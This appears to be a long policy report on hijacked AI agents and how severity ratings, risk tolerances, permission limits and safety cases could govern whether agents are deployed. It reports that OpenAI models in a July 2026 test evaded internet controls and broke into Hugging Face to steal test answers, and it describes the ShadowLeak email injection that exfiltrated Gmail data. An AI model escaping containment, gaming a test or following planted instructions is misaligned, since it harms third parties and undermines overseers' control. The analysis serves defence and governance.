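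ChatGPT's Deep Research agent can do long research tasks on its own, using the web and any accounts the user has connected. Researchers found a flaw, which they called ShadowLeak, that let an outsider's email cause the agent to find private data in a connected Gmail inbox and send it out. As with EchoLeak, the attack needed all three parts of the "lethal trifecta".

In ShadowLeak, the stolen data left OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the theft might therefore not appear in the user's browser or in an employer's monitoring of its own devices. The customer would then have to rely on OpenAI to detect the theft.

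Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged in September that it was resolved. There is no public evidence that anyone used it against real victims. It doesn't appear to have a published CVSS score, even though it could expose much the same kind of material as EchoLeak.

At least a month passed between the report and the fix. A deployment threshold for agent compromise would have been most useful during that period, because OpenAI could have used it to decide whether to leave the Gmail connection on, restrict it or switch it off. OpenAI would have needed to consider how severe the flaw was and how likely somebody else was to find it before the fix was ready.

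### The Binance theft

The Binance attack took five months, according to the company's investigation, which Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises:

1. In June 2026, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets.
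2. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware.
3. On October 20, they used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of systems belonging to two wallet developers.
4. On October 29, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises withdrawals.

The thieves took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from the first five wallets within four minutes. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that they then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies and were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied it.

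Tether and Circle, which issue cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar, froze more than $1.5 billion and $800 million of the stolen money respectively (Huamani (2026), in *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted*). By November 3, the total frozen or intercepted was about $2.85 billion, leaving roughly $3.45 billion beyond reach. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses, suspended deposits and withdrawals while it checked its systems, and revoked the authorisation that the thieves had abused.

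Holcman (2026) interviewed Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, for *How North Korean hackers turned Binance's own internal AI into a weapon*. Segal argues that the attack was new only because the victim had an AI tool for the attackers to use. The rest of the attack consisted of a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Cybore has a commercial interest in fake interviews because it sells a system for detecting suspicious behaviour on video calls, but Binance's chronology largely supports his argument.

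Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, put more emphasis on the attackers' use of AI. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes him as saying after the theft, "AI is just making hacking so much easier now." That may be true in general, but the remark is not evidence that AI made this attack easier. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, suggests that the fake recruiters might have used AI to fabricate their personal photos and videos, but acknowledges that this is unclear.

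Landymore's headline also overstates how much AI was to blame. The first engineer wanted to install an AI coding tool, but the malware came in a tampered copy of Homebrew, ordinary software that programmers use to install other programs. Someone with no interest in AI could have clicked the same malicious advertisement.

### How much of the loss came from the AI tool

The AI tool seems to have helped the thieves reach the computer they used for the theft. AsiaOne reports that they compromised two engineers' computers through the advertisement and the interview, then used a third engineer's computer for the theft. The third computer was presumably among those they reached with the tool on October 20. But Hart (2026), in *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach*, writes that the attackers used credentials from the interviewed employee's device to reach the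 wallet infrastructure. If so, the tool may have mattered less.

Even if the tool was on the route, it doesn't follow that it caused the whole loss. Removing any one of several weaknesses might have stopped the theft, so the same reasoning would assign all $6.3 billion to the fake interview, and all of it again to the overly broad permission. A better approach is to ask what would probably have happened without the tool. If *q* is the probability that the thieves would have stolen the same amount anyway, and they would otherwise have got nothing, the expected loss due to the tool is:

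Loss due to the tool = $6.3 billion × (1 − *q*)

If *q* were 90%, the tool would account for $630 million; if it were 50%, $3.15 billion. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of *q*, but there are reasons to think it was high. The thieves were patient and skilled, and had already controlled an engineer's computer for weeks. They also don't seem to have been in a hurry, since they stole the money nine days after using the AI tool.

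Security Alliance, a group that investigates cryptocurrency thefts, estimates that intruders had access to two other companies, Bitget for about six weeks and AFX for about three. Segal calls Binance the first large incident in which the victim's own AI tools appear in the public record. If that is right, the intruders in the two earlier cases had no publicly known help from their victims' AI tools.

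On the other hand, Binance had caught the June infection and might also have caught a more conventional attempt to spread from one computer to another. A trusted internal tool could have let the attackers avoid detection, which is a good reason not to put the tool's share at zero. But the evidence points more strongly to the wallet permissions, which allowed one script to withdraw billions of dollars.

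It is also unclear what "hijacked" means here. Constantin and Segal both describe what the attackers gained with the AI tool, but not how the attackers controlled it. They may have planted text for it to read, or they may have used it as the engineer could. The second would be closer to using a stolen password than to prompt injection. In that case, a model that resisted every malicious email might still have followed the attackers' commands, because they would have seemed to come from a legitimate user.

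The theft was more than six times California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk, but far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It would count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53 only if a frontier model materially contributed to it. The public accounts don't establish that the tool ran on a frontier model, and the tool's contribution to the theft is in doubt.

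The AI tool in the $6.3 billion theft has no known severity score. CVE numbers usually go to products that other people use, so a flaw in a company's internal tool may never receive one. CVSS also rates what a flaw makes possible rather than what happened, which is why EchoLeak has a score of up to 9.3 despite having no known victims. A developer that looked only at published scores would miss the theft, which is the most expensive case.

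### Cases in which no outsider took over the agent

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The unreleased model was responsible for much of the activity, according to OpenAI's technical report.

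OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that they were trying to cheat on a test by stealing the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models five days later.

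OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, but now attributes the break-in to misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind the company has found. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses causes that include "difficult tasks without a safe exit" and the coverage of safeguards in internal tests. These are problems with how OpenAI trained and tested its models, and fixing them would not necessarily make a customer's agent harder to hijack.

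The incident still helps show how much harm a hijacked agent could cause, because capable agents pursuing the wrong goal broke into a well-known technology company. An attacker who redirected a similar agent might be able to do the same without having the skill to break in personally. The incident doesn't show how likely a hijacking is, since no outsider tried to influence the models.

However, the incident can't be used to estimate how often a hijacking would cause such harm, because the models were already working on hacking tasks with some of their normal safeguards off. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The company made that judgement after the event, and detecting an attack doesn't always mean stopping it in time. Even so, a hijacker of a deployed agent would face obstacles that the test had removed.

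Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cyber benchmarks had already suggested that models could carry out this kind of attack. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real software flaws, Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded 157 times (about 17%) and GPT-5.5 120 times (about 13%). Although most attempts failed, an attacker may need only one working exploit.

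Some other losses have an even weaker connection to agent compromise. Coinkite, a Canadian company, used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard bitcoin wallets, and the tools missed a critical flaw. Attackers later stole over $100 million in bitcoin, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents. The attackers didn't use the AI tools in the theft, and a human reviewer could have missed the same flaw.

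### Limits of the public evidence

Databases and papers often use similar names for demonstrations, near misses and actual attacks. For example, the subtitle of the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the flaw as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. This is accurate in that Copilot was a real product, but a reader could easily take it to mean that criminals had attacked real companies.

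The OECD monitor also includes hazards that have not yet harmed anyone. *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss Limits* (OECD, 2026) describes a service that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on users' accounts. Users can limit their losses by setting limits on a subaccount, but the service has no built-in limit. The danger is plausible, and a hijacked agent could make it worse, but the entry describes no loss or attack. Counting it with EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, Coldcard, Hugging Face and the Binance theft would give six "incidents". Only the Binance theft involved an outsider who used a company's AI system to help cause a confirmed loss.

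The small number of confirmed attacks might mean that criminals still find other methods easier, as Anthropic judged in its reply to CAISI, or that victims don't notice attacks. ShadowLeak could have bypassed a customer's own monitoring, and a stolen email stays in the inbox, so its owner has no obvious reason for suspicion. The reliability of a vendor's claim of "no known exploitation" therefore depends on which records the vendor kept and searched.

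Companies also choose what to disclose and when. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of October 30 mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop and unauthorised withdrawals, but no AI tool. Binance disclosed the tool only in its fuller report on November 3. Without that report, the theft would look purely conventional. Smaller companies with smaller losses may never publish a second report.

Employees may hold back information too. Segal points out that someone who runs malware during a secret job interview has a reason not to report it, because doing so means admitting to the interview. He doesn't suggest that this happened at Binance, but he expects such reports to be late and incomplete unless companies promise in advance not to punish employees for reporting.

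Published flaws are also a selective sample. Security researchers rarely publicise failed attempts, and they have more to gain from finding a way into Copilot or ChatGPT than into an obscure company's internal assistant. Known flaws are therefore concentrated in products whose makers have large security teams and can fix a hosted service for all users at once. An internal tool like Binance's gets less outside scrutiny, and its owner may learn about a weakness only after an attacker has used it.

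Even with a full list of successful attacks, estimating the likelihood of hijacking would require knowing how many agents were in use, how often attackers targeted them and what each agent could access.

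## Published proposals for tying severity to deployment decisions

Developers and researchers have published four main proposals for handling attacks on agents. A company can fix the underlying flaws like any other security flaws, set a numerical limit on risk, restrict what any one agent can do, or write a safety argument for each deployment. These proposals require very different amounts of evidence, which matters in practice because nobody knows how often attackers target agents.

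### Leaving agent attacks to product security

Software companies already have teams that receive reports of security flaws, rate them and fix them. If those teams also handled attacks on agents, frontier safety frameworks could concentrate on catastrophes. OpenAI divides its work roughly this way. It explains in its Preparedness Framework that it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work also covers lesser harms.

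A flaw in an email assistant may need a fix within days, and involving the senior staff who review catastrophic risks might mainly delay it. The people best placed to limit the damage may not work for the model's developer. The Frontier Model Forum expects developers to anticipate how people will use their models and to keep working on defences against prompt injection. Deployers, the companies that offer agents to users, can run them in sandboxes, limit their permissions, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs for investigations. Tool suppliers and the websites that agents visit also have a role, and users decide what to let an agent do.

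A deployer often knows which accounts an agent can reach, so it can judge severity better than the developer can. It can also impose limits that hold even when an attacker fools the model. The Forum's examples include a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials, and one-time access to sensitive information.

Dividing the work like this can leave a gap if developers assume that deployers will limit permissions, while deployers assume that the model will resist attacks. The Forum doesn't specify who should withdraw an agent if another party neglects its part, or how severe a flaw must be to justify withdrawal. The division is also less meaningful when one company plays several roles, as OpenAI does with dots.

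### Microsoft's bug bar

Microsoft has a more definite rule, called a bug bar, which sorts flaws by severity and sets deadlines for fixing the serious ones. The bug bar is part of the Security Development Lifecycle, a process that has been mandatory across Microsoft since 2004. Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* gives the example of requiring teams to fix every known flaw rated Critical or Important within a specified time. Microsoft advises teams never to relax the bar once they have set it.

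Microsoft extended its severity ratings to AI products in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). It now rates prompt injection by what the attacker can achieve and whether the victim has to do anything. An attack that steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions on that user's behalf, is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to do something, such as click a link. A team can answer those two questions in minutes, whereas an AIVSS score requires a full CVSS assessment and ten further ratings.

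EchoLeak would be Critical on this scale if asking Copilot an ordinary question doesn't count as user interaction, and Important if it does. Scorers could disagree about that here too, but it would matter less because Microsoft's example rule sets a deadline for both ratings. It would matter much more under a rule that covered only Critical flaws.

The ratings are too coarse to identify a catastrophe. Microsoft's table would rate an attack Critical whether it exposed one inbox or a million. That is acceptable for deciding how soon to fix the flaw, but less helpful if the company also has to decide whether to keep the product running in the meantime.

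Under Microsoft's separate bug bar for Windows, if an attacker can combine a flaw with something the software does by design to achieve a more serious kind of attack, Microsoft rates the flaw as the more serious kind. This rule suits agents well. In the mailbox example, the assistant searches and sends mail by design, so a reviewer following the rule would rate the planted email by the resulting data leak.

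The same document is less strict about chains of separate flaws. It rates a flaw Low if it lets an attacker fake part of the screen as one step in a larger attack, even when the victim is then exposed to a different browser bug. A chain of several modest flaws could therefore still avoid triggering the threshold.

### Whether a bug bar can stop a release

A bug bar sets a repair deadline rather than a deployment threshold, though some of Microsoft's rules do apply before release. Older Microsoft guidance required teams to test file-reading code with many malformed inputs if the files might come from an untrusted source, and to fix what they found according to the bar. An agent reading a stranger's email is similar because an outsider also supplies its input.

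But Microsoft lets teams ask for exceptions. A team that can't meet a deadline must explain why, list any short-term measures that reduce the risk, and give a repair plan and an expiry date for the exception. The severity of the risk determines how senior the approving manager must be. A product with a known Critical flaw can therefore stay in use if a sufficiently senior manager agrees. This is weaker than an automatic suspension, but it leaves a record of who accepted the risk and for how long.

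The main objection is that prompt injection differs from ordinary bugs. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) points out that a company may be unable to fix such a finding, or even to reproduce it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) likewise notes that because AI systems are probabilistic, their flaws are harder to classify, report and repair. tianpan.co also cites HackerOne figures for 2025 in which prompt injection findings rose by 540%. If a flaw can't be fully fixed, a deadline for fixing it may just lead the company to keep renewing exceptions.

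Defenders of the product-security approach can reply that a company does not have to fix the model to block a particular attack route. Microsoft patched EchoLeak and OpenAI patched ShadowLeak, although neither has solved prompt injection. Removing a permission can also count as a fix. This argument is good for a single flaw in a hosted product, where one change protects every user. It is less convincing when the weakness is that the agent both reads strangers' mail and has access to private data, because removing either ability would remove much of the product.

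A security team's warning may also not reach the people who decide on a release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees warned top executives about security months before the company's models escaped from their tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The warnings concerned OpenAI's own testing, not customers' agents, but a launch date could override a severity rating in the same way.

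Microsoft already applies its ratings to prompt injection, so this approach needs less new evidence than a numerical risk limit. To show that it works, a company could publish how quickly it fixes Critical flaws in agents, how many exceptions it grants, and how often a low-rated flaw later appears in a serious attack.

### Putting a number on acceptable risk

A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that AI companies did not seem to use risk thresholds and instead used capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do. A risk threshold could cover attacks on agents without a new category, because it applies however the harm comes about.

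Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because harm is what people want to limit, but harder to assess reliably. They therefore suggest that companies define acceptable risk, use it to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. If risk estimates improve, companies could use the risk thresholds more directly.

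Converting a risk limit into a capability limit is sensible for a danger such as bioweapons, where the model's knowledge accounts for much of the risk. It works less well for agent compromise, because a capability limit leaves out the agent's permissions and its exposure to untrusted material.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, go further. Their proposal, from the non-profit SaferAI, begins with a risk tolerance, meaning a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed. One of their examples is a yearly chance of no more than 10% that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then needs two kinds of measurement:

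- **Key risk indicators** stand in for the danger. A model's score on a set of hacking tasks is one example.
- **Key control indicators** stand in for the strength of the safeguards, such as how often attempts to jailbreak the model succeed.

The developer sets paired thresholds for the risk and control indicators. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach the matching one, or the developer pauses development. The frontier frameworks use the same if-then structure, but here the required safeguards follow from a stated amount of acceptable harm.

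Any two of the three quantities determine the third. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer accepts a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million loss. If its model would create a 20% yearly chance without safeguards, the safeguards must prevent at least 95% of those losses. If a better model raises the chance without safeguards to 40%, they must prevent at least 97.5%.

Campos and colleagues use the same $500 million and 1% in an example they call fictional. In it, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, needs a particular level of security against theft. That security would not help with hijacked agents, because an attacker who plants an email doesn't need to steal the model. The $500 million loss is half the $1 billion figure in SB 53, which has no probability attached.

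### Where the probabilities would come from

Campos and colleagues want developers to connect a test score to a sum of money by writing out the steps that could lead to each kind of harm and estimating the probability of each step. They borrow the method from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers draw event trees, which trace the consequences of an initial failure, and fault trees, which work back from a disaster to its possible causes.

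Experts would supply many of the estimates, perhaps through a Delphi survey, in which they answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. For instance, researchers could ask which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points. These tasks would form a benchmark that links a model's results to estimated changes in risk.

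SaferAI's method handles exploit chains better than a bug bar does, because its scenarios are themselves chains. It can also account for some changes after release. Campos and colleagues call a model's capabilities the most important risk indicator, but they also want developers to monitor changes in the tools and scaffolding used with it. They suggest setting further limits based on real incidents, in case the original estimates were too optimistic.

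Small errors in each estimate can compound into a very large error in the result. Suppose a developer multiplies three estimated probabilities and gets a yearly risk of 0.5%, below its limit of 1%. If each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 13.5%. The extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because some would cancel out, but they are more plausible if the same experts made the same mistake in all three estimates.

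Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking capabilities to amounts of harm is still difficult. They argue that developers already accept some level of risk whenever they choose safeguards, but in a way that outsiders can't examine. Critics can dispute the level if it is stated as a number. In the short term, a developer can also describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability, as in the critical infrastructure example.

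That reply is a better reason to publish the estimates than to rely on them. With a range as wide as 0.02% to 13.5%, a company in a hurry could make a plausible case for the low end. Campos and colleagues try to guard against this by separating the managers who make risky decisions from the people who advise on them and adding independent auditors. They also think regulators should, in principle, set the risk tolerance. In aviation, the US regulator limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane.

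When Campos and colleagues wrote in February 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of this kind. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has since given figures for severity, which are only part of a tolerance. For hijacked agents, the rest would require data on how often attackers try, how often each step succeeds in a particular product, and how much the victims lose. Agent developers have only a handful of public incidents to draw on, and their test results go out of date within months, whereas aviation regulators have decades of flight records.

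### Agents that lack one dangerous permission

A developer can avoid most of that estimation by assuming that a prompt injection will eventually succeed and limiting what the attacker can gain. Willison applied this approach to data theft in June 2025 with his "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication.

In October 2025, Meta turned this idea into a design rule called the Agents Rule of Two. In a single session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it can process untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, for instance by approving its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes files or makes payments without leaking anything.

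Each way of following the rule makes an office assistant less useful in a different respect.

| What the assistant lacks | What it can still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Search internal mail and write to colleagues | Help with messages from new customers and other strangers |
| Private data and sensitive systems | Browse the web and send messages from an account of its own | Any task that needs the user's files or accounts |
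| Changes and outside communication | Read all mail and write summaries | Replies, bookings and payments without the user's involvement |

Many people want an assistant because it can do all of these things. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that banning the full combination may help in higher-risk uses, and leaves deployers to weigh security against usefulness. It also raises the possibility of granting each permission only when a task needs it and revoking it immediately afterwards. This would preserve more of the agent's usefulness, but it works poorly for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day from the user's inbox.

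Human approval has its own weaknesses. Users may click through requests without reading them, which the Forum warns can create an "illusion of oversight". When several agents work in parallel, a person can't practically check every output. A company could then formally follow the rule while its agents acted with almost no oversight.

The rule can also miss an attack chain that runs through more than one agent. Suppose one agent reads web pages and writes notes, and a second agent with access to private mail reads those notes and sends messages. If the second agent's designer treats the notes as trusted, neither agent seems to have all three properties, but the notes could still carry an attacker's instructions from a web page to the second agent. An agent's memory could carry such instructions from one session to the next. To apply the rule properly, a developer has to look at the whole system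 and track where each piece of text came from, as CaMeL does.

A more serious limitation for frontier models is that an agent can do great harm without access to its user's data. An agent with only web access and the ability to run code satisfies the Rule of Two. If its model can break into well-defended systems, an attacker who hijacked the agent might be able to use it against another company. The rule limits what an attacker gains from the agent's permissions, but it does much less to limit what they gain from the model's own skills, which capability thresholds are meant to cover.

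Meta's rule is also a yes-or-no test. It treats an agent that can see one person's calendar much like one that can see a hospital's patient records, so a deployer still has to judge how sensitive the data is.

A company can apply the rule without knowing the attack success rate, which is a great advantage. The company does need an accurate list of each agent's permissions and evidence that software outside the model enforces them. Knowing how many useful tasks each restriction prevents would also help, since losing those tasks is the main reason a company might refuse to apply the rule.

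Meta published the rule, but that doesn't show how many of its own products follow it. OpenAI's dots can read emails from strangers, search private mail and send messages, so the rule would require supervision. A dot whose user had told it never to ask permission would break the rule. OpenAI relied on successful attacks being unlikely when it released dots, whereas Meta's rule would have limited the harm an attack could do.

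### A written safety case for each deployment

Other industries often require a company to argue in writing that a system is safe before people use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this document, called a safety case, as an evidence-based report arguing that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a similar definition that also ties the argument to a particular context.

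Safety cases are attractive for agents because they apply to a specific deployment context. A developer could need one argument for a model behind a chat window and another for the same model with access to customers' bank accounts. The second argument would have to address hijacking if it could plausibly cause harm in that deployment, even if the developer's framework had no category for it. It could also combine different kinds of evidence, such as attack success rates, limits on permissions and the speed of monitoring, without reducing them to one score.

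Google already requires safety cases, but only for models that reach its Critical Capability Levels, so a weak model with wide access might never need one.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI on September 28, 2026, sets out guidelines for reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by being rewarded for completing tasks. The guidelines do not cover product releases. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new levels of capability bring new complexity.

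The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes the procedure in more detail. The training team writes an argument covering how it aligns, contains and monitors the model. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.

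One provision comes close to tying a security flaw to a decision to stop. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new vulnerability, OpenAI is to start a plan for pausing all affected training runs. The test is whether the argument for safety still holds without the assumption the flaw undermined, so the flaw doesn't need a particular severity score. The provision could therefore cover a chain of flaws, because even a minor one would count if it defeated a safeguard on which the rest of the argument depended.

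OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice internally when it published them. In August, it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run over security while it strengthened safeguards, as eWeek reports in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Pausing a product that millions of customers use would be harder commercially. In November, OpenAI described its safeguards for each stage of a model's life in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The heading for external deployment refers to misuse and misalignment, the two dangers OpenAI emphasised for Astra.

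Critics can object that a company writing its own safety case will tend to argue for the decision it already wants to make. OpenAI's dissent reports, vetoes, and plan to give auditors enough access to check the argument partly address this concern. The dissent reports and vetoes give a worried employee more power than an email to an executive does. But the people with vetoes work for OpenAI and may also feel pressure to meet a release date. Buhl and colleagues identify further work that must be done before safety cases can substantially inform decisions about frontier AI.

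### NVIDIA's tests of a complete agent

A safety case for an agent would need evidence about the whole system, and Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA have published a method for collecting some of it. They argue that CVSS suits conventional flaws but is no longer sufficient for agents, because a small weakness in one component can harm the user elsewhere in the system. They class prompt injection of the model as low impact and risks from chaining tools as high impact.

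Before release, an attacking agent tries to compromise the system in a sandbox while an evaluating agent records what happens. The results go into reports on the remaining risk and into "failure gates", which could stop a system that does badly. Setting a gate's pass mark still requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. After release, the evaluating agent can raise an alarm when the deployed agent's actions cross limits set during testing, and the system can respond by undoing changes or switching to read-only mode.

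NVIDIA tried the testing method on its own AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web and writes reports. The team inserted malicious text at chosen points inside the system, then checked its effect at three later stages: the first summary, the revision and the final report. They used 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs and 6,930 measurements.

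This design gives much better information about chains than a single success rate. If an attack affects the first summary but not the final report, the developer learns that a later stage stopped it. In attack-graph terms, the tests estimate the probability of each later step, given that the malicious text has already reached a certain point.

The team doesn't estimate how likely the attack text is to reach the model. For the indirect attacks, they put it straight into the search results, because writing a document that the search system would reliably retrieve takes a long time and depends on the configuration. This is a reasonable shortcut for finding weak components, but a safety case would still need separate evidence of how often the text reaches the model, or would have to assume that it always does.

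The research assistant was also fairly easy to study. It follows a fixed sequence of steps and doesn't choose its own tools, so the researchers knew in advance where an attack could go. An agent that decides whether to open a file, run code or send an email has far more possible paths for an attack. Ghosh and colleagues left the part of their framework that would oversee a whole system to future work.

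They also warn that a change to the model, tools or code can make a risk assessment obsolete soon after the team completes it. A developer can repeat the tests after its own updates. But if a customer connects the agent to a payment system, the original safety case may no longer apply, and the developer may not know about the change.
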